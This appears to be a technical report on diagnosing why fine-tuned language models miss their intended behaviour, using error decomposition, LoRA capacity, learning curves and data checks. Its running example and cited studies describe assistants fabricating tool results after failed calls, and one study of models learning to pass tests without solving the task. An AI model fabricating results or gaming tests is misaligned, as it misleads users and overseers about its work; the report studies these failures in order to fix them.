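# Capacity, optimisation or data: finding out why a fine-tuned model misses the intended behaviour

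## What fine-tuning changes and how it can miss its target

Fine-tuning is further training of a machine-learning model after a long first round called pretraining. In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast body of text. The resulting model is good at continuing text but is not yet an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with a prompt that begins a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B, a model with pretraining only, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline under an internet gambling law and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, gave only the name and the dates in office.

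In both models, the weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) determine the probability of every possible response to a prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights to make the responses the developers want more likely. Often the probabilities shift too little, or in the wrong direction, and the model keeps doing something its developers meant to stop. The developers then have to work out what went wrong before they try to fix it. The model, or the part of it they trained, may be too small for the behaviour. Training may have stopped at poor weights. There may have been too few examples. The score that guided training, or the cases it covered, may have differed from what the developers had in mind.

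### Three forms of fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts, each paired with a response for the model to imitate. Training raises the log-probability of every response token, given the prompt and the response tokens before it.

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked. It raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that does this to the language model in one step. The older method first trains a separate reward model to score responses in place of a human judge, then trains the language model to produce responses that score well.

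That second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model writes its own responses, a scorer gives each one a number (the reward), and training raises the average reward. The scorer can be a reward model or, when answers can be checked, a program that compares the final answer with the correct one.

InstructGPT, a well-known early system, used all of this in sequence. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, fitted a reward model to human rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts, and ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 more. Human raters preferred the outputs of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. A model can therefore have far more capacity than the intended behaviour needs and still miss that behaviour.

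The forms of fine-tuning also differ in whose responses the model trains on, which *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the main division of the field. Responses supplied from elsewhere can demonstrate behaviour that the model would almost never produce unaided. Training on the model's own responses corrects the mistakes it makes, but if only complete success is rewarded, a behaviour that never appears in the samples receives no reward.

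Reinforcement learning usually carries a brake. Developers keep a copy of the model from which fine-tuning starts, the reference model, and subtract a KL penalty from the reward. In the notation of Rafailov and colleagues, training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, π is the model in training and π_ref the reference model. The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part, and β sets how much that counts. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only near the kind of text on which its makers trained it, and without a brake the model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. DPO has the same trade-off built into its loss.

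### The target, the score and the reachable behaviours

The intended behaviour, or target, is what the developers want the model to do in the situations it will meet. The training objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers, such as the log-probability of the demonstrations, the margin between paired responses, or the reward minus its penalty. The objective differs from the target even when the two agree closely. Lambert calls the reward signal in training from human feedback "at best a proxy objective".

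A fine-tuned model can also miss its target because it is trained on only a sample of the cases it will meet. The training data are the examples used to adjust the model's weights, and held-out data are examples kept back to test it on cases it was not trained on. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) shows why held-out data are necessary, using the example of a predictor that sorts papayas into tasty and not tasty. The predictor memorises the label of every papaya in the training data and answers "not tasty" for all others. Its error on the training data is zero, but if half of all papayas are tasty, its error on new ones is one half.

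How the developers draw the held-out set also matters. Ouyang and colleagues split their prompts by user, so that no user's prompts appeared in both the training and test data. A random split would have let near-copies of training prompts into the test. But even a carefully drawn held-out set resembles the data it came from, so it lacks any kind of case that is missing from the whole collection.

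The remaining definition concerns what training could have reached. The hypothesis class is the set of behaviours the fine-tuning set-up could produce for some setting of its trainable weights. The developers fix it before training starts, by choosing a model and choosing which of its weights may move. In full fine-tuning every weight may move. That is expensive for a large model, and many developers instead use low-rank adaptation, LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed. It freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction to some or all of the weight matrices:

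W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The number r is the rank, and the constant α scales the correction. Training adjusts only A and B. B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially gives the same outputs as the original.

A 4096 by 4096 weight matrix W holds 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, A and B each hold 8 × 4096 = 32,768, for a total of 65,536, or 1/256 of the full matrix. A turns an input list of 4,096 numbers into 8, and B expands those 8 back into 4,096. Whatever the adapter adds to the layer's output therefore depends on only eight quantities, whereas full fine-tuning could use thousands. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026) write LoRA as minimising the loss subject to a limit on the rank of each change, which in effect states the hypothesis class explicitly.

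The parameter count alone does not show a shortage of capacity. Hu and colleagues found that an update of rank one or two could be enough in a model whose matrices had a full rank of up to 12,288. A fine-tuning task may require only a small change to abilities the model already has.

### An assistant that still makes up results

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. A company has an assistant that calls tools to query databases, open files and fetch web pages. When a call fails, the assistant sometimes invents a result and presents it as real. The company trains a LoRA adapter to make it report the failure instead. The developers then test it on failed calls it has not seen. It still invents a result in 12% of the cases that resemble the training data and 20% of those that resemble real use.

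OpenAI trained GPT-5 for very nearly this target. It disabled tools or made them return error codes, then rewarded the model for admitting that it could not finish. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the thinking version still gave deceptive answers in 11% of browsing tests with broken tools, compared with 61% for its predecessor o3. The two models also differ in other ways, so we cannot attribute the whole drop to this training.

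Measured rates also depend heavily on which failures a test contains. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced one model to call tools that never returned a usable value. The model was never dishonest when the tool reported an error, but it was dishonest 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success with the value blanked out. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, saw a similar pattern with four agents on working files and databases. The agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs when the data was truncated but plausible, and in 15.3% when permission was refused. However, in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found false claims of success in 22.8% of responses even though they showed the models a visible failure every time. Among the first three models tested, these claims were concentrated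 in cases where the user demanded a forced choice or asked for the failure to be concealed, and were close to zero under a neutral request.

So the invented assistant's two figures could come from the same behaviour. Suppose it makes up a result in 5% of openly reported failures and 40% of silent ones. If one held-out case in five is a silent failure, the overall rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%. If silent failures make up three-sevenths of real use, the rate there is 20%. The different mix of failures would explain the gap between the two tests, but not why the assistant does so badly on silent failures. Each of the explanations could account for that.

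The adapter may be too small. To spot a silent failure, the model must notice that a table has too few rows or that a date is stale, and perhaps no rank-8 change to this model can add that skill. Even the best rank-8 adapter would then fail on the hard cases, which are more common in real use. The repair would be a higher rank, full fine-tuning or a larger model. Evidence from other systems makes this explanation less certain. Sethi and colleagues cut dishonest responses from 14.10% to 0.87% without changing the weights, by adding one sentence to the prompt that required the model to declare, before answering, whether retrieval had worked. That model had the ability but was not using it. The result does not show whether a small adapter could have made the model use it unprompted.

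Poor optimisation can produce the same visible failure. Training may stop before it reaches a good setting of A and B, with the easy cases learned and the hard ones half-learned. One common cause is reusing the settings from full fine-tuning. In experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, reported in *LoRA Without Regret*, the best learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) was about ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning can also fail when the model rarely or never produces the behaviour being rewarded. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, isolated this problem by rewarding models only for producing one exact sentence. Qwen2-7B, which started out producing it about 3.5% of the time, showed no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B, which started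 at about 0.5%, never learned it. Small size alone doesn't explain the failure, because the larger Qwen3-8B, which did not produce the sentence at all, failed as well. A team with an optimisation problem needs a better learning rate, a longer run, a reward with partial credit, or some demonstrations to start from, and a bigger model may not help.

Another possibility is that the adapter was large enough and the optimiser worked well, but there was too little data. With only a few dozen silent failures among the examples, training could have fitted those particular cases without learning a rule that generalises, much as the papaya predictor memorised its sample. The model would then fail fairly often on unseen cases of the same sort, and more often still on the less familiar cases that come up in real use. In that situation, the company should collect more examples of the kind it already has.

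More of the same would waste money if the problem were the cases or the score. If nearly all the training cases are calls that return an error message, they barely cover the failures that matter most, and the company needs a different kind of example. Sethi and colleagues point out that common tool-use benchmarks give the same score to a fabricated value and an honest report of failure, because neither is the right answer. A reward built that way slightly favours fabrication over honesty, since a guess is occasionally correct.

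Even when the reward favours honesty, the KL penalty can leave a model still fabricating some results. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best possible model under the penalised objective gives each response its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled to sum to one. Suppose the reference model made up results half the time, an honest report earned one point more than a made-up one, and β was 0.5. The best possible model would still make up results in 1/(1 + e²) of cases, or 12%. Because that model would already be optimal under the training objective, a higher rank or a longer run would not reduce the rate. The developers would have to lower β or widen the gap in reward.

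Too little capacity, too few examples and poor optimisation correspond exactly to what learning theory calls approximation, statistical and optimisation errors. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the analysis of these errors. A wrong score and a missing kind of case are additional causes. The same assistant can have several of these problems, so fixing one may only partly reduce the 12%. The wrong repair can also do harm. For example, if the reward favours confident answers, a larger adapter gives training more room to produce them.

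## How the total error divides into parts

The company's assistant still makes up a result in 12% of the failed calls that resemble its training data. To divide that 12% among its causes, learning theorists compare the assistant with three hypothetical predictors: the best one possible, the best one its adapter could express, and the one that fits its training examples most closely. Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced a two-part version of this split in the 1970s, assuming that training finds the closest fit. In 2007, Bottou and Bousquet added a third part by dropping that assumption in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*.

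### Four predictors and the gaps between them

A loss is a number for how badly a response misses. Let L(f) be the average loss of a predictor f over all the cases that could have turned up in the training data, weighted by how often they do. Let L_n(f) be its average loss over the n examples that did turn up. Developers can compute L_n exactly, but they can only estimate L. The split uses four predictors:

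- f* has the lowest L of all possible predictors.
- f_H has the lowest L of any member of the hypothesis class H.
- f_n has the lowest L_n of any member of H.
- f̂ is the model that training actually returned.

Start with L(f̂), then add and subtract the expected losses of the other three. The total stays the same, and the terms regroup as

L(f̂) = L(f*) + [L(f_H) − L(f*)] + [L(f_n) − L(f_H)] + [L(f̂) − L(f_n)]

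L(f*) is the lowest loss any predictor can achieve. The bracketed terms are, in order, the approximation, estimation and optimisation errors. Bottou and Bousquet average each of them over the random draw of the training set. Brown and Ali (2024) point out in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* that the sum holds for any loss. It is an algebraic identity and requires no assumptions about neural networks.

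For the assistant, let the loss be 1 for a made-up result and 0 for an honest report, so that L is the rate of fabrication. Suppose the best possible predictor would fabricate in 1% of failed calls, because a few of them return data indistinguishable from a real answer. The best rank-8 adapter fabricates in 3%, so the approximation error is 2 points. The adapter that fits the training examples best fabricates in 7% of new cases, so the estimation error is 4 points. The adapter that training produced fabricates in 12%, which is the only one of these rates the company sees, and the remaining 5 points are optimisation error.

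Bottou and Bousquet list how each term typically responds to a change in the set-up:

| Change | Approximation error | Estimation error | Optimisation error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger class | falls | rises | no general direction | rises |
| More examples | stays the same | falls | no general direction | rises |
| Longer training | stays the same | stays the same | falls | rises |

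Enlarging the class adds candidates, so its best member is at least as good as before. But more candidates will fit the sample by luck, and f_n may be one of them. For predictors that are linear in d adjustable weights, Bottou and Bousquet give c√(d/n) as an upper bound on the estimation error, where c is a constant, so using four times as many examples halves the bound.

That formula is little help with an adapter. A rank-8 adapter on one matrix has 65,536 weights, so with 5,000 examples √(d/n) is already 3.6, and a failure rate cannot exceed 1. Jiao and colleagues describe bounds that depend on the size of the weights instead of their number, and these can stay useful for very wide networks.

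Experiments also give some reason to doubt that estimation error always rises as the class grows. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2018) reports networks in which bias and variance both fell as width increased. Bias is the error of the average prediction across many training sets, and variance is the scatter around that average. Brown and Ali show that estimation error contributes to both, so they are not simply other names for approximation and estimation error, as many writers assume. In one of their experiments, the bias of a regression tree fell to zero as the tree grew deeper, while its approximation error did not. The width experiments therefore show that the total error fell, but not whether estimation error did. The "rises" in the table is best read as a tendency.

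Which error term dominates depends on whether examples or computing time is the tighter limit. If examples are scarce and computing time is plentiful, developers can in principle train until the optimisation error is negligible. If time is the limit, a rough fit to many examples can beat a precise fit to a few. Most fine-tuning seems to be limited by examples, but optimisation error may still matter there. Bottou and Bousquet analysed training algorithms on convex losses, where training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Neural network losses offer no such guarantee, so a long run on a small data set may settle on a poor solution and stay there.

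### Two ways to measure optimisation error

The optimisation error, L(f̂) − L(f_n), can be negative. The predictor f_n does best on the training examples, but training may return another member of the class that does better on new cases. Suppose f_n is the memorising papaya predictor, which gives the wrong answer for half of all new fruit. A run that stopped before it had memorised everything might return a predictor that is wrong for only a fifth of them, so its optimisation error would be −30 percentage points. Developers sometimes stop training early on purpose to get this effect, a technique called early stopping.

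The other two terms cannot be negative, because f* is the best predictor of all and f_H is the best in the class. The estimation and optimisation errors also cannot add up to less than zero, because f̂ is in the class too and cannot do better than f_H. A negative optimisation error can therefore cancel at most all of the estimation error. It also complicates the last row of the table, because longer training then makes the model worse as it pushes the optimisation error up towards zero.

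Jiao and colleagues measure optimisation error on the training sample instead. Their version is O = L_n(f̂) − L_n(f_n), which is never negative, because f_n has the lowest training loss by definition. They also replace the estimation error with a uniform term, S, the largest difference between L(f) and L_n(f) for any f in the class. The loss of the trained model then obeys a chain of steps:

L(f̂) ≤ L_n(f̂) + S

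= L_n(f_n) + O + S

≤ L_n(f_H) + O + S

≤ L(f_H) + O + 2S

The first step replaces expected loss with training loss and the last step reverses this, each adding at most S. The third step holds because f_n fits the sample at least as well as f_H does. Subtracting L(f*) from both ends shows that the loss above the floor is at most the approximation error plus 2S plus O.

This upper limit is often loose, because S depends on the worst member of the class, which training may never come near, and the chain counts S twice. Suppose the assistant fabricates in 4% of its training cases and f_n in none. Then O is 4 points, compared with 5 in the exact split. S is at least 8 points, because the assistant fabricates in 12% of new cases, 8 points more than in training. The limit is therefore at least 2 + 16 + 4 = 22 points above the floor, while the true figure is 11.

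Theorists still need the looser version for a guarantee, because they can often bound S without knowing which model training will return. The exact split is better for explaining a failure that has already happened, and the running example keeps to it.

### Target mismatch

All three terms concern the loss that training measures, on the kind of cases it draws from. The company cares about something else, the rate at which the assistant fails in real use. Call that rate T(f). Then

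T(f̂) = L(f̂) + [T(f̂) − L(f̂)]

and the bracket is the target mismatch. For the assistant it is 20% − 12% = 8 points. The full account of the 20% is a floor of 1, then 2 for approximation, 4 for estimation, 5 for optimisation and 8 for mismatch.

Mismatch can come from the score, the cases, or both. Let M(f) be the true rate of failure on cases like those in training. Then T − L is the sum of M − L, the part due to the score, and T − M, the part due to the cases. In the example, the loss counts made-up results correctly, so M equals L and all 8 points come from the cases. If the company had used a reward model that misclassified a quarter of the made-up results as real, training would have measured a failure rate of 9% instead of the true 12%, and the score would have contributed another 3 points.

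The 8 points also follow from the mix of failures described earlier. The mismatch is the rise in the share of silent failures multiplied by the gap between the fabrication rates for silent and openly reported ones: (3/7 − 1/5) × (40% − 5%) = 8 points. It therefore depends on the model as well as the data, so a repair aimed at one term can change another. If a better-tuned run cut the fabrication rate on silent failures from 40% to 20%, the rate on training-like cases would fall from 12% to 8%, and the mismatch would shrink to about 3.4 points with the mix unchanged.

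Supervised fine-tuning usually minimises a loss based on log-probabilities, which can't be subtracted from a percentage. Developers can instead measure all four predictors by their failure rates. The terms still add up to the total, but f_H and f_n minimise the log-probability loss rather than the failure rate, so the approximation and estimation terms can be negative too. The example avoids this problem by using a loss that counts fabrications directly.

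A mismatch term has precedents. *LLM-Inspired Pretrain-Then-Finetune for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses a Transformer (the network design behind most language models) for businesses that must make decisions about thousands of products with few sales records for each. The model learns first from synthetic data and then, through a LoRA adapter, from real records. The paper splits the model's error into an approximation error, a generalisation error from fine-tuning, and a "domain gap" between the synthetic data and the real environment. In its experiments, fine-tuning on real records gradually corrected for poor synthetic data. The assistant's mismatch is harder to correct because it lies between the fine-tuning data and real use. Jiao and colleagues point out that when a model learns from one domain for use in another, more data from the first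 does not remove a fixed discrepancy between the two.

### What the class contains in fine-tuning

In textbook examples, the hypothesis class might be "all straight lines". For the assistant, it is the set of all models the company could get by choosing values for A and B in every adapted layer while the other weights stay frozen. The class depends on the rank, the choice of layers and the frozen weights. The same rank-8 adapter on a different pretrained model gives a different class, because the frozen weights determine most of what the model computes.

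Raising the rank in the same layers can only enlarge the class, so it cannot raise the approximation error. For example, a rank-16 adapter can copy any rank-8 adapter by leaving half of its directions unused. The trained rank-16 adapter may still be worse, because the other error terms can grow. The experiments on adapter rank in a later section always measure the sum of the terms. Adapters that cover different layers cannot always be compared this way. A rank-64 adapter on a few layers and a rank-8 adapter on all of them can each make changes to the model that the other cannot, so we cannot tell from the definitions alone which has the lower approximation error.

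Training explores only part of this set, because it starts at the reference model, takes a limited number of steps and, in reinforcement learning, usually includes a KL penalty for moving away. One could reasonably define the class as only the part that training can reach. Bottou and Bousquet treat penalties in general this way. If Ω(f) measures a predictor's complexity, minimising L_n(f) + λΩ(f) amounts to minimising L_n(f) alone among predictors whose Ω is below a limit, and a larger λ means a lower limit. The starting point can have a similar effect without any penalty. Jiao and colleagues describe conditions on scaling and initialisation under which training stays close to a linearised copy of the network at its starting weights, and in the extreme case the network learns no new features.

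Suppose some setting of A and B would bring fabrication down to 3%, but gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that training uses, never reaches it from the reference model. Whether this is a capacity limit or an optimisation limit depends on whether the class includes every setting of the adapter or only those that training reaches. The likely repair is a good reason to prefer the broader definition. If a different learning rate, or a few demonstrations to start from, would take the same adapter to 3%, then the adapter already had enough capacity. Under the narrower definition, the class would grow whenever someone changed the learning rate, and "too little capacity" would cover almost any failure. For example, Qwen3-1.7B never learned the one sentence that Clay and colleagues rewarded, so it would count as too small to write that sentence.

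From here on, this report therefore uses the wide convention, in which the class contains every behaviour that some setting of the trainable weights would produce, whether or not training can find it. If training misses a good setting, the resulting error counts as optimisation error. The KL penalty is treated as part of the training score, so the failures it causes count as target mismatch. A larger adapter or a better optimiser would not remove them, as the earlier example with β = 0.5 showed.

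Under this convention, optimisation error includes both the error from a badly chosen learning rate, which a team might fix in an afternoon, and the error from failing to reach settings that no affordable run would ever find. A large optimisation error is therefore not necessarily easy to fix.

### From single tokens to whole responses

The example treats each response as simply right or wrong. A language model writes one token at a time, and small errors in its probabilities can build up. Jiao and colleagues give a bound for this. Let y be a response of m tokens, let h_j be the prompt together with the tokens before the jth, and let p̂ and p* be the trained model's probabilities and the true ones. Then

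|p̂(y) − p*(y)| ≤ |p̂(y_1 | h_1) − p*(y_1 | h_1)| + … + |p̂(y_m | h_m) − p*(y_m | h_m)|

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Replacing the model's token probabilities with the true ones, one at a time, turns the model's product into the true product. Each replacement changes the product by at most the difference between the two token probabilities, because the remaining factors are all at most 1. So if every next-token probability is within 0.001 of its true value, the probability of a 200-token response is within 0.2 of its true value. At 2,000 tokens the bound is 2, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The bound is only an upper limit, and the actual error may grow much more slowly with length.

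Each error in this sum is for a particular token after a particular beginning, whereas the training loss averages over all of them. Jiao and colleagues note that a guarantee for every response would also have to track how probable each beginning is. This matters for the assistant. If silent failures make up one in a thousand of its training cases, the model could be badly wrong about the token that begins its report of a non-existent result, and the average loss would barely rise.

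The review also covers a case in which approximation error vanishes. Under certain assumptions, a one-layer Transformer can reproduce the true next-token probabilities exactly if its width is of the order of V^(L+1), where V is the vocabulary size and L is the sequence length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and sequences of only ten tokens, that width is about 5 × 10⁵¹. A proof that large enough networks can represent a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a network of practical size can.

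### An attempt to fit the terms to data

Researchers have tried to estimate terms like these from many training runs, most famously for pretraining. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the final losses of more than 400 language models with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, which for text is the unpredictability that would remain for a perfect predictor. A/N^α stands for the approximation error. B/D^β covers estimation and optimisation together, because the models go through their data only once and never reach f_n. The formula takes its name from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights that the team then trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

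Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the fitted values were inaccurate. They recovered 240 of the data points from a published plot and fitted the formula again. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the new fit nearly halves the data term, from 0.142 to 0.075. The weights term falls only from 0.085 to 0.082, and the floor rises. Much of the inaccuracy was optimisation error, because the original fitting program had stopped too early. The poor fit could easily have been mistaken for a flaw in the formula.

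There is also evidence against the formula's shape. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) trained all their models with near-optimal learning rates and batch sizes so that poor tuning would not distort the comparison. They found that increasing model size and data together lowers the loss by more than the formula's two separate terms predict. Adding one exponent to link the terms cut prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The exact split still holds, because it is true by construction. Approximation error depends only on the class, so this interaction must lie in the combined estimation and optimisation term, which Hoffmann and colleagues had assumed to be independent of model size. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) also reports that two general-purpose regression methods predicted held-out runs better than the formula did.

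Chinchilla's practical advice, to increase model size and data in roughly equal proportion, has proved more robust than the estimates of the individual terms. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice held under a range of perturbations to the analysis. The terms are hard to estimate even with many runs. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of runs and looked for other curves that fitted at least as well as the standard method's. Among these curves, the predicted amount of computation needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

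### Why one training run cannot reveal the terms

A team with a single fine-tuning run has far less information. It knows the loss on the training data and can estimate the loss on held-out data, but both figures describe f̂. The error terms also involve f*, f_H and f_n, which the team can't learn from the run. Suppose a second company sees the same 4% error on training cases, 12% on held-out ones and 20% in real use, but its 12% consists of a floor of 1 point, 9 points of approximation error, 1 of estimation error and 1 of optimisation error. Although the two companies' training reports could be identical, the second needs a larger adapter, while the first would gain most on the held-out cases from better optimisation.

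Estimation error compares two models, f_n and f_H, on the same distribution of cases. It therefore differs from the gap between training and held-out loss, which compares one model on two sets of cases. In the running example, the gap is 8 points and the estimation error is 4. A flat training loss also does not show that optimisation has finished. Jiao and colleagues note that, because the loss of a neural network is generally not convex, reaching a point where it no longer changes does not limit how far it is above the lowest loss available.

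Part of a single run's optimisation error may be due to chance, which only repeated runs would show. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (Luo, Wang and Tang, 2026) reports that identical fine-tuning configurations can lead to substantially different results. It treats the final score as a random quantity that depends on the initial weights, the order of the data and small irregularities in the computation.

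Target mismatch is the easiest term to observe because it concerns f̂ alone. But measuring it takes cases and a score that training did not use, so it isn't in the training log either. For the other terms, the team has to change something and train again, or find a stand-in for the predictors it lacks. Jiao and colleagues use a stand-in in their most complete proofs. Nobody can compute f_n, so they compare the trained network with one they constructed by hand and know to be good.

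## Held-out checks: too few examples, missing cases or the wrong score

The company can learn more about its assistant without further training. It can score the current model on different cases and measure the behaviour it wants instead of the quantity that guided training.

### Four measurements on one model

Each row of this table changes one thing from the row above, so a jump between neighbouring rows points to that change.

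| Measurement | Assistant's failure rate | What a jump from the row above suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Training score on the training cases | 4% | (no row above) |
| Training score on held-out cases of the same kind | 12% | Too few examples |
| Intended behaviour on those held-out cases | 12% | A wrong score |
| Intended behaviour on cases from real use | 20% | Missing or under-represented cases |

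Measuring the intended behaviour requires comparing each value in the assistant's reply with the tool's logged output. Here the training score already counts fabrications correctly, so the two figures for the held-out cases agree. With the faulty reward model described earlier, they would be 9% and 12%. If training minimises a log-probability loss, the company should also work out the fabrication rate on the training cases, so that all four figures are in the same unit.

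To check whether the mix of failures explains the jump from 12% to 20%, the company reweights its held-out failure rates, 5% for openly reported failures and 40% for silent ones, to the mix in real use. This gives 20%, as calculated earlier, so the mix explains the whole jump. If real use had shown 26%, the remaining 6 points would need another explanation, such as kinds of failure that the collection lacks or harder versions of the kinds it has.

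A high figure in the top row would be evidence against a shortage of examples, because a model with too few examples can usually fit the ones it has. More likely causes would be a small adapter, poor optimisation, a strong KL penalty or training labels that contradict each other. A low figure there followed by a jump on held-out cases is the usual sign of too little data. The jump is not the same as the estimation error, though, and the company has to vary the amount of data to estimate that more closely.

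### Learning curves

A learning curve plots the score against the number of training examples. The company might train the same adapter on 500, 1,500 and all 5,000 of its examples, with each larger set containing the smaller one, so that the two differ only in the examples added. Repeating this with a different random order shows how much the scores depend on which examples came first.

The curve can separate the two companies that looked identical in the previous section, the first with 4 points of estimation error and the second with only 1. Suppose estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and the other terms stay fixed. The held-out rates would then be:

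| Training examples | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 21% | 14% |
| 1,500 | 15% | 13% |
| 5,000 | 12% | 12% |
| 50,000 (projected) | 9% | 11% |

The first company should buy more examples. The second would gain less than a point from ten times as many, so its problem has a different cause.

Real curves are harder to read than these. If each run makes one pass through its data, a larger data set also means more training steps, so an improvement might come from the extra steps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) controlled for this when they trained reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no better result than one, whereas one pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better. They also found that models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000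 comparisons. A team whose 10% and 30% subsets both fall below such a threshold will see a flat line and may wrongly conclude that data doesn't help.

A curve can also look flat at large dataset sizes while more data is still helping. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on growing sets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons, adding prompts in a fixed order. They used each reward model to pick the best of many sampled responses, and a much larger scorer then judged the picks. The best gain each reward model achieved followed a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this formula fitted the points with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for plain log M and 0.571 for a straight line in M. If the formula continues to hold, the next tenfold increase in comparisons would add about nine-tenths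 as much as the last one did, even though the curve seems to have levelled off by 300,000 when plotted on an ordinary axis. Plotting the number of examples on a logarithmic axis makes the continuing improvement visible.

### More of the same or more variety

A learning curve built from the company's existing collection shows the value of more examples like those, but not of a kind of example the collection lacks. Suppose one kind of failure makes up a share q of what the process supplying the training data produces. Among n examples, the company can expect qn of that kind. If q is one in 10,000, a set of 5,000 has a 61% chance of containing none, and a set of 50,000 has a chance of less than 1%. Collecting more data from the same process will eventually turn up rare cases, at great expense, but it won't turn up any if q is zero.

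Estimation error shrinks in the meantime, because the model gets a better picture of the cases the process does supply. Grangier and Iter (2021), in *The Trade-offs of Domain Adaptation for Neural Language Models*, prove a limit with both effects in it. For a model trained on text from a distribution D and tested on text from a target distribution T, given enough training text,

loss on T ≤ H(T) + KL(T, D) + ε

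H(T) is the unpredictability of the target text itself, which no model can remove. A large enough training set can make ε arbitrarily small. The KL term measures how far the target distribution is from the training distribution, and it is the same for a thousand examples as for a billion. If silent failures make up a fifth of training cases and three-sevenths of real ones, this difference adds 0.13 to the KL term. If they make up only 1% of training cases, it adds 1.30, and if they are absent, the term is infinite and the limit is useless. The result is only an upper limit, and it concerns models of whole texts. A model may still generalise to cases it never saw, but nothing in the training loss makes it do so.

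To test for missing variety, the company can add 2,000 examples to each of two copies of the training set. One copy gets examples drawn like the old ones, and the other gets examples covering a wider range of failures (truncated tables, stale dates, blank values marked as successes). The adapter and the number of training steps stay the same. If the model trained on the varied set does better in real use, the problem was missing cases. If the two models do equally well and both beat the original, the problem was too few examples. The company should also score both models on the old kinds of case, because the varied set adds fewer examples of those and the model trained on it may do slightly worse on them.

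### Contradictory labels

Some data problems come from examples that shouldn't be there. If one in ten of the demonstrations for some kind of failure shows a made-up result, the log-probability loss is lowest for a model that makes up results in one in ten such cases. More data from the same source, a larger adapter or a longer run won't change that. The company can look for contradictions by grouping cases with the same or nearly the same tool output, then having a person read the groups in which the responses differ on whether the call worked. An even simpler filter for this assistant is to flag any demonstration whose reply contains a value that isn't in the tool's output.

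The harm from bad labels depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) built a puzzle environment in which a model could pass the tests without solving the puzzle, and they measured the two separately. When as little as 1% of the demonstrations showed this kind of cheating, the model learned it in supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning then amplified it. In the company's set of 5,000, 1% would be 50 examples, few enough to miss in a casual check. By contrast, when Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random, so that 33.6% of their 300,000 comparisons pointed the wrong way, the learning curve kept its shape, though the fit for the smallest reward model fell from 0.992 to 0.951. Those errors fell mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality and partly cancelled out, whereas the cheating demonstrations all showed the same trick.

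Contradictory labels can also leave some training examples permanently unlearned, a sign that becomes more useful in combination with other tests.

### The reversal curse

The reversal curse is the best-known case of a failure that looked like a limit of the models but went away with different data. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came before the description for 30 people, and after it for another 30. A further 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to see whether the model would learn from them that such facts are reversible. Each fact had 30 paraphrases for each order it appeared in, for 3,600 documents in total.

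The team then asked about the facts in new wording. When the question followed the training order, the largest model, with 175 billion weights, gave the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50.0% of the time. When the question reversed the order, it scored 0.1% and 0.0%. The model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one from the data set.

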